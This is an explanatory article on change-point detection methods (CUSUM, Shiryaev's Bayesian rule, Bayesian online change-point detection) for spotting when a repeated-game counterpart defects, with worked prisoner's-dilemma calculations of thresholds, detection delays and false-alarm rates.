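# Detection delay and false alarms when change-point methods judge another agent's behaviour

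## Thresholds, detection delay and false alarms

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with recognising, from a stream of noisy observations, that the process producing them has changed. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces the first work, in the 1920s and 1930s, to quality control. Walter Shewhart plotted measurements from a production line on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page improved on this with a detector that adds up evidence over time, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". People have since used these methods to detect epidemics, failing machines and intruders in computer networks.

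An agent that deals repeatedly with another agent faces the same kind of problem. A firm in a cartel sees its own sales and has to guess whether a rival has secretly cut its price. A player in a repeated game sees the other player's moves, some of which are mistakes or experiments. Here, the observed agent is called the counterpart, and the model of its normal behaviour is called the baseline. The counterpart defects when it stops cooperating or begins to work against the observer's interest. An observer that reacts late to a defection keeps losing in the meantime, while one that reacts to noise punishes a counterpart that has not defected and may start a real conflict.

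### The problem

In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) consider observations X_1, X_2, ... that arrive one at a time. Each may be a move, a payoff or a price. The observations follow a baseline distribution, f0, until an unknown moment, the change point, and another distribution, f1, from then on. After each observation, the observer decides whether to raise an alarm or wait for the next one, using only the observations so far. An alarm raised when no change has occurred is a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of observations that pass between a change and the alarm.

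An observer could avoid all delay by raising the alarm at once, or all false alarms by never raising it, but limiting both requires a trade-off. The observer sets this trade-off by choosing a threshold, the level of accumulated evidence at which the detector raises its alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, against noise with a standard deviation of 1, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detector caught the change 60 observations after it happened. With a threshold of 1, it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

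### Why an ordinary test fails

A conventional significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the observer fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. For example, the observer might collect 100 rounds, compare the counterpart's rate of cooperation with the baseline rate, and call the difference real if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In a continuing relationship, the observer has no fixed sample size and tests repeatedly, so the 5% rate no longer holds.

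If the observer runs the test on a fresh batch each time, the probability of at least one false alarm after 20 batches is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even if the counterpart never changes. If the observer instead tests all the data so far after every new round, this probability grows more slowly because successive tests share data, but it still keeps growing. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the observed and the expected average, measured in standard errors, will eventually cross any fixed limit, so a stricter limit only delays the false alarm. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping, and Xie (2026) raises it for language models that people query repeatedly in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*.

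Pooling all the data also delays detection. If the counterpart cooperated for a thousand rounds and then began to defect, the first fifty rounds of defection hardly move the overall average. The observer therefore takes longer to notice the change when the past record is better.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, removes the first defect. It keeps a running sum of evidence for one distribution against another and stops as soon as the sum leaves the interval between two thresholds. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two distributions is the true one (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). But Wald's test assumes that a single distribution produced the entire sequence. When the change comes at an unknown point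 in the middle, the observer also needs to know where to start the sum.

### From the log-likelihood ratio to CUSUM

The unit of evidence in Wald's test and in Page's is the log-likelihood ratio of an observation,

l(X) = ln( f1(X) / f0(X) ).

The log-likelihood ratio of an observation is positive when the observation is more probable under the changed behaviour than under the baseline, and negative when it is less probable. Suppose a counterpart cooperates with probability p0 under the baseline and with a lower probability p1 after the change. A cooperative move then contributes ln(p1/p0), which is negative, and an uncooperative move contributes ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is positive. If uncooperative moves are very rare under the baseline, a single one contributes a large amount.

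The ratio is useful because its mean goes from negative to positive when the change occurs. The mean of l(X) is −D(f0‖f1) while the baseline holds and D(f1‖f0) after the change. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence that one observation gives for the first distribution over the second when the first is true. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and its value generally depends on their order.

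The modern form of Shewhart's chart compares l(X) for only the latest observation with a limit. This works for large, sudden faults, but it ignores earlier observations, so a small change may go unnoticed for a very long time. Page's detector uses the earlier observations too, and one can build it in a few steps.

CUSUM keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios from the first observation. The total drifts downward as long as the counterpart follows the baseline and upward after the change, so its lowest point lies roughly at the change point. CUSUM therefore measures the evidence for a change by how far the total is above its lowest value so far. This height equals the largest sum that can be obtained by starting at any past observation and adding up to the present, so at every moment CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the strongest evidence for a change. Kazari, Kanellopoulos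 and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, describe it as a set of Wald's tests, one begun at each observation, with an alarm as soon as any of them crosses the threshold.

There is no need to run them all. If the best sum up to yesterday is positive, it pays to extend it; if it has fallen below zero, it pays to drop it and start afresh. One line of arithmetic does the work:

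S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + l(X_t)), with S_0 = 0,

and the detector raises the alarm at the first t for which S_t ≥ h, where h is the threshold. The observer has to remember a single number. The reset to zero also cures the dilution problem, because a long record of cooperation earns the counterpart no credit: however well it has behaved, S cannot go below zero, and the climb to h is never longer than from there.

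### Measuring the two errors

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing ever changes. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate for an observer who restarts the detector after each alarm. When the threshold is high, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed, as Xie and colleagues note, so a detector with an average run length of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 100 observations and about a 63% chance within the first 1,000. In a relationship where a single accusation does lasting harm, the average run length should be many times the number of observations expected over the relationship.

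Delay is harder to define, because it depends on when the change comes and on what happened just before. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proposed a criterion that takes the worst case of both. If τ is the time of the alarm and ν is the change point, the criterion is the average of τ − ν (counted as zero if the alarm came before the change), given the observations before ν, for the worst possible ν and the least favourable preceding observations. Lorden's own version adds one to the count, a difference of convention. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes the criterion as the longest average delay, guaranteed regardless of how the observations behaved before the change.

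The worst case for CUSUM is a history that leaves S at zero when the change occurs, since any positive value would already be closer to the threshold. S starts at zero, so one can find the worst-case delay by simulating a change at the first observation.

Moshe Pollak thought Lorden's measure too pessimistic and proposed a milder one, which averages over the histories that have not yet set off an alarm and takes the worst case only over the change point. The right choice depends on who chooses the moment of change. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a result of George Moustakides that Lorden's criterion is the right one against an adversary that sees the same observations as the detector and times the change accordingly, while Pollak's fits an adversary that knows how the detector performs but cannot see the data. A counterpart in a repeated game usually knows its own past moves and can wait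 to defect until a run of good behaviour has brought the sum down to zero, so Lorden's worst case is plausible there.

### What a threshold buys

The threshold h = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. The reason is easiest to see through a bet in which a gambler stakes one new unit of money on every observation and leaves all earlier stakes and their winnings on the table. Each observation X multiplies every stake on the table by f1(X)/f0(X). As long as the baseline holds, the average multiplier is 1, because weighting f1/f0 by f0 and summing over all outcomes gives the sum of f1, which is 1. The game is therefore fair, so when the gambler stops, the expected total on the table equals the expected number of units staked, which is the expected number of observations.

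That total has a name, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and Veeravalli and Banerjee use its fairness (in technical terms, a martingale property) to bound the false-alarm rate of a detector based on it. The bound carries over to CUSUM. The quantity e^S is the value of the single most successful stake at the moment of alarm, and one stake cannot be worth more than all of them together. When CUSUM raises its alarm the total is therefore at least e^h, and

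average run length = expected total at the alarm ≥ e^h.

Setting h = ln γ makes the right-hand side equal γ. The same reasoning underlies e-values, a newer measure of evidence used in the tests of equilibrium play discussed later.

This is a lower bound, and the true average run length can be much higher. In the simulated example above, a threshold of 1 guarantees an average of only e, or about 2.7, observations, but the stream ran for 112 observations before the false alarm. An observer who needs an exact average run length has to simulate the baseline and adjust h.

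The delay follows from the drift. After the change S gains D(f1‖f0) per observation on average, and in the worst case it must climb from zero to h. Wald's identity, by which the expected value of a sum at a stopping time is the mean of one term times the expected number of terms, turns this into an estimate:

detection delay ≈ h / D(f1‖f0) = ln γ / D(f1‖f0),

apart from a correction for the amount by which the last step overshoots the threshold. Nor can a cleverer detector do much better. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) states the limit: as γ grows, every rule that respects the false-alarm constraint has a worst-case delay of at least about ln γ / D(f1‖f0), and CUSUM attains it.

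In this formula, the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length between false alarms and is inversely proportional to D, which reflects the size of the change. To make false alarms ten times rarer, the observer raises h by ln 10, about 2.3, and waits 2.3/D observations longer. Squaring the average run length, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, doubles the delay. For a shift of size δ in the mean of normally distributed noise with unit variance, D equals δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. A tenfold reduction in false alarms therefore adds about 8 observations to the delay when δ = 0.75 and about 460 when δ = 0.1.

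If the loss per round is proportional to δ and the delay is proportional to 1/δ², the total loss before detection is proportional to 1/δ, so subtler defection does more damage in total. Kazari and colleagues faced this problem in their model of a player who watches its own payoffs for signs of manipulation. They assume a finite horizon and a minimum damage that the attacker wants to cause at each step, because an attacker with unlimited time would make the damage per step vanishingly small and remain hidden almost for ever.

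### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM as a practical device and did not prove it optimal. In 1971, Lorden published the first minimax theory of change detection, which judges detectors by their worst case. He proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal: as the permitted false-alarm rate goes to zero, the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible one goes to 1. Moustakides proved in 1986 that for every γ, not just very large ones, CUSUM with its threshold set to give an average run length of exactly γ has the smallest worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, among all rules with an average run length of at least γ.

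CUSUM's exact optimality assumes that both distributions are known, that the observations are independent, and that each additional observation of delay adds the same penalty. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) notes that the optimality depends on this linear penalty. If the penalty grows too quickly relative to the information, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule, although a simple adaptation of it is optimal for penalties that grow exponentially. Losses to a defecting partner may well compound in this way, for instance when the partner uses its gains from one round to take more in the next.

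### Shiryaev's version: a prior on the change point

Lorden's observer knows nothing about when the change will come. Albert Shiryaev had earlier solved the problem for an observer who has an opinion on the matter. In Shiryaev's model the change occurs at each step with the same probability ρ, provided that it has not occurred yet. This ρ is the hazard rate. The observer keeps one number, the probability p that the change has already happened given everything seen so far, and updates it in two moves. Before the new observation, p rises to p' = p + (1 − p)ρ, since the change may have come in the meantime. Then Bayes' rule takes in the observation X:

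new p = p'L / (p'L + 1 − p'), with L = f1(X)/f0(X).

The detector raises the alarm when p reaches a threshold A. A false alarm now has a single probability, averaged over the prior. To keep this probability at or below α, an observer can set A = 1 − α, because the probability that nothing has changed is then at most α when the alarm is raised. Shiryaev proved that when A makes the false-alarm probability exactly α, no other rule with a false-alarm probability of at most α has a smaller average delay.

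For small α the delay is about |ln α| / (D(f1‖f0) + |ln(1 − ρ)|), which is the earlier law with a term added for the prior. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of α, it grows slowly as false alarms become rarer. In simulations that Veeravalli and Banerjee report, with a shift of one standard deviation and a hazard rate of 0.01, raising the threshold from its lowest to its highest value cut the false-alarm probability from 12% to less than 6 in a million, a factor of about 20,000, and raised the average delay from 6.9 observations to 27.6. Their refined formula overestimated the delay by almost half at the lowest threshold and by about 9% at the highest, so these approximations are more reliable when false alarms are rare.

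The extra term in the denominator can mislead. If the expected change is slight and the assumed hazard rate is high, the prior outweighs the data, and p reaches the threshold mainly because time has passed. An observer who believes that partners defect often will then eventually accuse one with little evidence from that partner's behaviour. Letting ρ go to zero removes the prior's influence and yields the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which is the gambler's total from the argument above. Bayesian online change-point detection belongs to the same family but tracks the time since the last change.

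### What a learning counterpart breaks

The classical results assume that the observer knows f0 and f1, that the observations are independent, and that the distribution changes once, abruptly and permanently, from f0 to f1. A counterpart that learns violates all three assumptions, but some violations have more serious consequences than others.

Not knowing f1 is the least serious problem. An observer seldom knows how a partner will defect, and Lorden's 1971 paper already covered the case in which f1 belongs to a family with an unknown parameter. As Kazari and colleagues restate the theorem, it is enough to start a one-sided test at every observation, each with a probability of at most 1/γ of ever giving a false alarm. The combined detector then has an average run length of at least γ, and its delay is about ln γ divided by the KL divergence of the change that actually occurred. This takes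 more computation, because the one-line recursion is generally lost and the detector has to go back over past data, or at least a window of them. Designing CUSUM for the least favourable pair of distributions within a plausible range takes less computation because it keeps the recursion, but it usually performs worse than a detector built on the correct pair.

Dependence between observations is also manageable if the observer has a correct model of how the counterpart responds to history, both before and after the change. Almost any agent that responds to what others do, such as one that copies the observer's last move, produces a sequence in which each observation depends on earlier ones. The observer can handle this by computing the log-likelihood ratio from conditional distributions, using the probability of each move given the history so far. Veeravalli and Banerjee report Tze Leung Lai's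 theorem that, under suitable regularity conditions, the bound e^h on the average run length still holds and the long-run average evidence per observation replaces the KL divergence in the delay formula.

The assumption of a fixed baseline does the most damage when it fails. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider it reasonable to treat the baseline distribution f0 as known when changes are rare or when the observer could estimate it beforehand. Neither condition holds for a counterpart that is still training. Its behaviour undergoes learning drift, gradual change that comes from ordinary learning rather than a decision to defect, so last week's data describe a policy it no longer follows.

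The effect on CUSUM can be worked out. Suppose that learning has brought the counterpart to a distribution q that is neither f0 nor f1. The average of l(X) is then

D(q‖f0) − D(q‖f1).

As long as q is closer in KL divergence to the baseline than to the defecting distribution f1, the average increment is negative and the sum keeps falling back to zero, though less reliably than before. Once q is closer to f1, the average increment is positive, and the sum climbs steadily until it causes a false alarm, after a time of about h divided by that average. Raising h lengthens the time to a false alarm exponentially when the baseline is correct, but only proportionally when the counterpart's behaviour has moved this far from it. The increase delays the detection of real defection just as much in both cases. The observer has to change the baseline, because no choice of h fixes this problem.

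An agent that is learning seldom changes its behaviour abruptly. Xie and colleagues review detectors for changes that pass through several temporary phases before they settle, and these detectors retain the first-order optimality of CUSUM under certain conditions. They also mention a variant closer to the observer's problem, in which the stream may undergo a harmless "nuisance" change and the detector should raise an alarm only for the critical one. To apply it, the observer needs a description of harmless change separate from the description of defection. Several of these difficulties can occur together in language-model systems. Xie points out that interactions in these systems are dependent and adaptive, that their behaviour may keep shifting after a change, and that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift while in use.

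## A partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, worked in numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. When the game repeats, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds, which gives both a reason to cooperate. In this section, "defection" means a single move, and "the change" means the partner's lasting turn against the observer.

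Suppose a partner intends to cooperate but defects by accident in 5% of rounds. After the change, it defects in 50% of them. The observer cooperates, sees every move and runs CUSUM, the detector described above, until it raises an alarm. The example is invented, and its figures are original calculations that treat the rounds as independent.

Tournament players have used a similar device. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a strategy called OFTF, which switches to permanent defection once an opponent has behaved randomly enough. Its original purpose was to cut losses against RAND, the standard strategy that plays at random. The partner in this example resembles RAND after the change. The observer then earns an average of 1.5 points per round by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so an alarm is useful.

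### What each move adds

A defection is ten times as probable after the change as before it (50% against 5%), so it adds ln 10 = 2.30 to the CUSUM. A cooperative move is 0.526 times as probable (50% against 95%), so it subtracts 0.64. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) explains that hospitals can use the same yes-or-no detector to watch for a rise in bad patient outcomes.

Before the change, the average step is 0.05 × 2.30 − 0.95 × 0.64 = −0.49, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average step is 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83, which is the KL divergence, D.

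A threshold of h = ln 1,000 = 6.91 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 rounds. One accident raises the sum to 2.30, and four cooperative rounds bring it back to zero. Three defections in a row add 3 × ln 10, which is exactly ln 1,000, so they reach the threshold from zero. Cooperative moves in between raise the number of defections needed, but four within seven rounds or five within twelve are enough. An observer could apply these rules by counting.

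For example, suppose that the partner's first six moves after the change are defect, cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, defect. The sum starts at zero and moves to 2.30, 1.66, 3.96, 6.27, 5.62 and 7.93, and the alarm comes in the sixth round. If the partner had defected only in the first of these rounds, the sum would have returned to zero by the fifth.

### Run lengths and delays

The table gives the two errors for three thresholds. The guaranteed run length is e^h and the first-order delay is h/0.83, both from the formulas in the previous section. The calculated figures come from listing the sequences of moves that take the sum from zero to the threshold, or back to zero, and adding up their probabilities. The calculated delays assume the sum is at zero when the change comes, and they include the round in which the alarm is raised.

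| Threshold h | Guaranteed run length | Calculated run length | First-order delay | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 = 4.61 | 100 rounds | 370 rounds | 5.5 rounds | 5.3 rounds |
| ln 1,000 = 6.91 | 1,000 rounds | 4,800 rounds | 8.3 rounds | 8.4 rounds |
| ln 10,000 = 9.21 | 10,000 rounds | 54,000 rounds | 11.1 rounds | 11.3 rounds |

Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length adds about 2.8 rounds of delay. The delay formula is surprisingly accurate in this example, partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. At the middle threshold, the last step takes the sum past the threshold by an average of 0.77, which adds about 0.9 of a round. The resets to zero shorten the delay by nearly as much, because the sum stays at zero instead of going negative if the partner cooperates in the first few rounds after the change. The two errors would not cancel as closely with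 other defection rates.

The delay also varies from case to case. With h = 6.91 and a sum that starts at zero, the alarm cannot come before the third round after the change. It comes by the seventh round in 54% of cases, and the slower cases raise the average to 8.4 rounds. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper bound on the average delay that adds a term for the size of the positive steps. Here that bound is 12.2 rounds.

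The guaranteed run length is much less accurate than the delay formula. At the middle threshold, the true average is about 4,800 rounds, almost five times the guarantee. Three accidental defections in a row would take 8,420 rounds to appear on average, but looser patterns, such as four defections in seven rounds, also trigger false alarms and shorten the average. Wald's older approximation, which ignores overshoot, gives about 2,000. Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, warn that this approximation can be inaccurate and that run lengths are harder to estimate than delays. While the partner still follows the baseline, the sum repeatedly hits its lower limit of zero, and the amount by which it would have gone below zero is too large to neglect.

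Because there are only two kinds of move, small differences in the threshold can also matter. If an observer rounds ln 1,000 up to 6.91, the threshold is slightly above three times ln 10. Three defections in a row then no longer set off the alarm, and the average run length rises from about 4,800 to about 7,700 rounds. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore check which patterns of moves cross it.

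### When the partner explores

The guarantee of 1,000 rounds assumes that the partner really does defect in 5% of rounds before the change. A partner that is still learning may defect more often because it is trying out moves to see what they earn. If it defects in a fraction r of rounds, the average step is

2.30r − 0.64(1 − r),

which turns positive once r passes 21.8%. Beyond that point the sum climbs to the threshold, even though the partner may still defect less than half as often as the one the detector was designed to catch.

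Exploration does damage well before that. At a defection rate of 15% the average step is −0.20, so the sum still tends to fall back to zero, but it reaches the threshold by chance far more often. Each stake placed by the gambler from the previous section grows tenfold when the partner defects and shrinks to 0.526 of its value when the partner cooperates. The average multiplier is 1 with 5% defections, which makes the game fair, but with 15% it is 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 0.526 = 1.95, and the proof of the guarantee fails.

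One can make the game fair again by raising both multipliers to a power θ that satisfies

0.15 × 10^θ + 0.85 × 0.526^θ = 1.

The solution is θ ≈ 0.30. A defection now roughly doubles a stake, and a cooperative move reduces it to 83% of its previous value. When the CUSUM sum reaches h, the largest of these stakes is worth e^(θh) instead of e^h, so the guaranteed run length is e^(0.298 × 6.91), or about 8 rounds. Basseville and Nikiforov derive the same bound in other notation, and *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (2022) uses a similar argument for a detector that adds up other scores instead of log-likelihood ratios.

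The next table applies this calculation to three defection rates, all with h = 6.91, and compares the guarantee with the calculated average.

| Defection rate without a change | Average step | Guaranteed run length | Calculated run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.49 | 1,000 rounds | 4,800 rounds |
| 10% | −0.35 | 55 rounds | 450 rounds |
| 15% | −0.20 | 8 rounds | 120 rounds |

The average run length that the observer can prove falls from 1,000 rounds to 8, which exaggerates the fall in the actual average. The calculated average at a 15% defection rate is about 120 rounds, still a fortyfold drop for a threefold rise in the defection rate. If the partner explores at this rate for only fifty rounds and then returns to 5%, the chance of a false alarm in those fifty rounds is about one in three, compared with about 1% in fifty ordinary rounds.

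At 21.8%, the average step and θ are both zero, so the bound based on θ is not useful. Basseville and Nikiforov give another lower bound for this case, h² divided by the average squared step, which comes to 32 rounds. The calculated average run length is 43 rounds. Extra defections can only make the alarm come sooner, so the average run length at 15% must also be at least 32 rounds, and the guarantee of 8 is clearly too low.

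The first-order delay formula becomes unreliable in the same region. Suppose the partner's defection rate actually changes to 25%, but the detector is designed for 50%. The average step is then 0.094, and the formula gives a delay of 73 rounds. The true delay must be under 43 rounds, because the alarm takes only 43 rounds at the lower rate of 21.8%. When the average step is small compared with the individual steps, random variation brings the sum to the threshold long before the average step alone would.

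A 5% noise level is modest by the standards of published tournaments. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes tournaments in 2004 and 2005 that included games with 10% noise. It also reports that a strategy called DBS came first in a noisy tournament. DBS describes its opponent by fixed rules and ignores occasional violations of them as possible accidents. Tolerance for isolated violations evidently helps in noisy games, and an observer with a CUSUM detector has to build it into the baseline.

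Learning can also make a partner more reliable, which leaves the baseline too high. If practice brings the accident rate down from 5% to 1%, false alarms become rarer even if the observer adjusts nothing. But to first order, an observer who keeps the old baseline still takes about 8.3 rounds to detect a change to 50%, while one who updates it could do so in about 4.3 rounds with the same guarantee of 1,000 rounds.

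### The price of a more tolerant baseline

The observer has two ways to restore a guarantee of 1,000 rounds for a partner that may explore at 15%. The first is to keep the old steps of 2.30 and −0.64 and raise the threshold h until e^(θh) equals 1,000. This requires h = 23.2, which increases the first-order delay for a partner that changes to 50% to 28 rounds.

It is better to recalculate the steps with a baseline of 15%. A defection then adds ln(0.50/0.15) = 1.20, a cooperative move subtracts 0.53, and the threshold can stay at 6.91. The defection rate at which the average step turns positive rises from 21.8% to 30.6%. Each round after the change adds on average 0.34 units of evidence instead of 0.83, so the delay rises from about 8 rounds to about 21.

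A subtler change takes far longer to detect. The next table gives first-order delays for partners that change to 50% and to 25%, each monitored by a CUSUM designed for that rate, with a guaranteed run length of 1,000 rounds.

| Defection rate after the change | Delay with a 5% baseline | Delay with a 15% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 rounds | 21 rounds |
| 25% | 31 rounds | 204 rounds |

A partner that defects in 25% of rounds looks much like one that explores at 15%. The KL divergence between them is only 0.034, less than a sixth of its value with a 5% baseline. An observer that cooperates with the 25% partner loses 0.75 points per round compared with full cooperation, or about 153 points before the alarm. Against the more blatant partner, the observer loses 1.5 points per round but only about 31 points in total, because the alarm comes much sooner.

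The observer cannot avoid this problem by designing the detector for subtle changes and keeping the 5% baseline, because that makes the detector less tolerant of exploration. If the detector compares 5% with 25%, the average step is positive at any defection rate above 12.8%, so a partner that explores at 15% will push the sum steadily upwards.

A better detector would not help much either. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that, if an observer knows only that the baseline belongs to some family of distributions, the best possible delay for long run lengths is about ln γ divided by the smallest KL divergence between the changed behaviour and any member of the family. If the family contains every defection rate up to 15%, then 15% is the nearest member for both partners in the table, so the first-order limits on delay are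 21 and 204 rounds.

Most of this tolerance is unnecessary while the partner is not exploring. For a partner that defects in 5% of rounds, the detector with the 15% baseline has a guaranteed run length of almost four million rounds. The observer required only 1,000, and the extra tolerance lengthens the detection delay. Using the tolerant baseline only while the partner is likely to be learning would reduce this delay, but the observer would need some way to tell when the learning has ended.

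More informative observations would shorten the delay without this difficulty. A move in the prisoner's dilemma has only two possible values, so it carries little information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to errors in a language model's output. Each observation there consists of 33 measurements for one token, the small unit of text that the model produces, and the estimated KL divergence is about 3.5. At that rate, enough evidence for a guarantee of 1,000 observations would accumulate in about two tokens. An observer in a repeated game might similarly gain from messages or response times, provided it knows how these look when the partner is merely learning.

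### Choosing the threshold from costs

So far the observer has picked a run length arbitrarily. To choose one with a reason, it has to compare the loss from a false alarm with the loss from delay. Let F be the loss from one false alarm, c the loss per round while a change goes undetected, and ρ the hazard rate. Suppose the observer restarts the detector after each alarm and the partner eventually returns to normal, so the same problem recurs.

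With an average run length of γ, false alarms cost about F/γ per round. Changes occur at a rate of ρ per round, and each one costs c for about ln γ / D rounds. The total cost per round is therefore about

F/γ + ρc ln γ / D.

The first term falls as γ grows and the second rises. The derivative is zero when

γ = FD / (ρc),

and the threshold is the logarithm of this number. The best run length is proportional to the cost of a false alarm. It is also proportional to D, because with stronger evidence the observer can afford more caution.

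In the example, suppose that a false alarm makes the observer defect, that the partner retaliates, and that both earn 1 point per round instead of 3 for the next twenty rounds. The observer loses 2 points in each, so F = 40. After a real change, the observer earns 1.5 points per round by continuing to cooperate when it could earn 3 by defecting, so c = 1.5. If a change occurs once in 500 rounds on average,

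γ = 40 × 0.83 / (1.5/500) ≈ 11,000 rounds,

which gives h ≈ 9.3 and a first-order delay of 11.2 rounds. A change costs the observer about 17 points before the alarm.

Even a run length of 11,000 rounds still leaves about a 4.5% chance of a false alarm before the next change when changes come every 500 rounds. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider a single change and minimise the average delay plus a weight times the probability of a false alarm. The weight here is F/c, or about 27 rounds of delay. With the first-order delay formula, this sum is also smallest at a false-alarm probability of about 4.5%.

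The observer needs only rough estimates of F, c and ρ, because they affect the delay only through their logarithms. If F doubles, the threshold rises by 0.69 and the delay by 0.83 of a round. Halving c or ρ has the same effect. Errors in D matter more, because D also determines how fast evidence accumulates.

F depends heavily on how the two players respond to an alarm. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) examines games in which players may revise their planned actions until a deadline. It compares milder retaliation with grim trigger, a strategy that punishes any deviation until the game ends. When players make errors, grim trigger soon locks both into losses. In simulations, the mildest of three levels of retaliation did best at all three error rates tested (2%, 10% and 30%).

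If a false alarm in this example ruined cooperation for 500 rounds instead of twenty, F would rise from 40 to 1,000 and the best guaranteed run length would rise to about 277,000 rounds. The threshold would be 12.5 and the delay about 15 rounds, only four more than before. An observer whose alarms lead to lasting conflict should accept this extra delay, although it would gain more by finding a milder response. The formula leaves out any effect of the threshold on whether the partner defects, an effect that matters for cartels.

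The formula also treats the guaranteed run length as the true one. The guarantee is too low, so the threshold is somewhat too high. The calculated figures from the first table show how much this matters. In 1,000 rounds with two changes, the observer loses the following amounts to delay and false alarms.

| Threshold h | Loss to delay | Loss to false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.61 | 16 points | 108 points | 124 points |
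| 6.91 | 25 points | 8 points | 34 points |
| 9.21 | 34 points | 1 point | 35 points |

A threshold of 6.91 does slightly better than 9.21, by about one point in a relationship where full cooperation earns 3,000. A threshold of 4.61 loses far more points. Lowering the threshold multiplies false alarms and saves only a few rounds of delay, so an observer who is unsure how many points each false alarm or round of delay loses should choose a higher threshold.

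This advice assumes the baseline is right. With the threshold at 6.91, an observer loses about 325 points per 1,000 rounds to false alarms alone if the partner's exploration leads it to defect in 15% of rounds, compared with 8 points if the partner defects in 5%. If the observer instead adopts the 15% baseline and applies the loss formula again, the best guaranteed run length is about 4,500 rounds, the delay is about 25 rounds, and the total loss is about 84 points per 1,000 rounds. The same first-order calculation gives 37 points for a partner whose accidental defections stay at 5%, so the possibility of exploration more than doubles the loss even when the observer allows for it correctly.

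## Bayesian detection of a switch in strategy

An observer who uses CUSUM has to specify in advance how the counterpart behaves before and after the change. Bayesian online change-point detection estimates both behaviours from the data. It extends Shiryaev's formulation to streams that change many times between unknown distributions. Adams and MacKay (*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, 2007) and Fearnhead and Liu (*On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*) derived the method independently. It works on payoffs as well as moves, and *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies it to the rewards an agent receives.

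### The time since the last change

The method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The observer never knows this number for certain, so it keeps a probability for every possible value and updates these probabilities with each new observation.

A run either continues, with probability 1 − ρ, or gives way to a new one, with probability ρ, the hazard rate. The observer then weighs each possibility by how well it predicted the new observation. If P(r) is the probability of run length r after the previous round, the new weights are

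weight of run length r + 1 = P(r) × (1 − ρ) × π(r), for every r ≥ 1,

weight of run length 1 = ρ × π(0).

Here π(r) is the predictive probability of the new observation, the probability the observer would have given it after seeing only the last r observations. A new run has no earlier observations, so π(0) comes from the prior alone. The observer then divides each weight by the total to get the new probabilities.

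The hazard rate is the probability that a run ends at a given age if it has lasted that long, and it may vary with age. Adams and MacKay derive it from a distribution over the gaps between changes. A constant rate of 1/λ means that the gaps average λ observations and that a run becomes no more likely to end as it gets longer.

Adams and MacKay place the possible change after the newest observation instead of before it, so their run lengths start at zero. With a constant hazard rate, the probability of run length zero then equals the hazard rate whatever the data, so an alarm rule for this version has to add up the probabilities of several short runs.

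The computation per round grows with the number of rounds, because each round adds one possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding run lengths in the tail of the distribution once their total probability falls below a limit such as 1 in 10,000. Fearnhead and Liu keep a limited number of run lengths by random resampling and prove a bound on the error each resampling step introduces.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on rock measurements from a well log, daily share returns from 1972 to 1975 and a century of coal-mining disasters. They set the average gap between change points by hand, at 250 observations for the first two and 1,000 weeks for the third, and judged the results by eye against jumps in the data and known events. These tests show that the method can follow large changes, but they don't measure its false-alarm rate.

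### Three defections after a good record

Suppose a counterpart has cooperated in 38 rounds and defected in 2, and then defects three times in a row. As in the previous section, the example is invented and a defection is a single move. The observer begins each run with a uniform prior, under which every defection rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This is the simplest case of the Beta-Bernoulli model, which *Non-stationary coin tosses* uses for a coin whose bias changes. After c cooperative moves and d defections in the current run, the predictive probability of another defection is

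(d + 1) / (c + d + 2).

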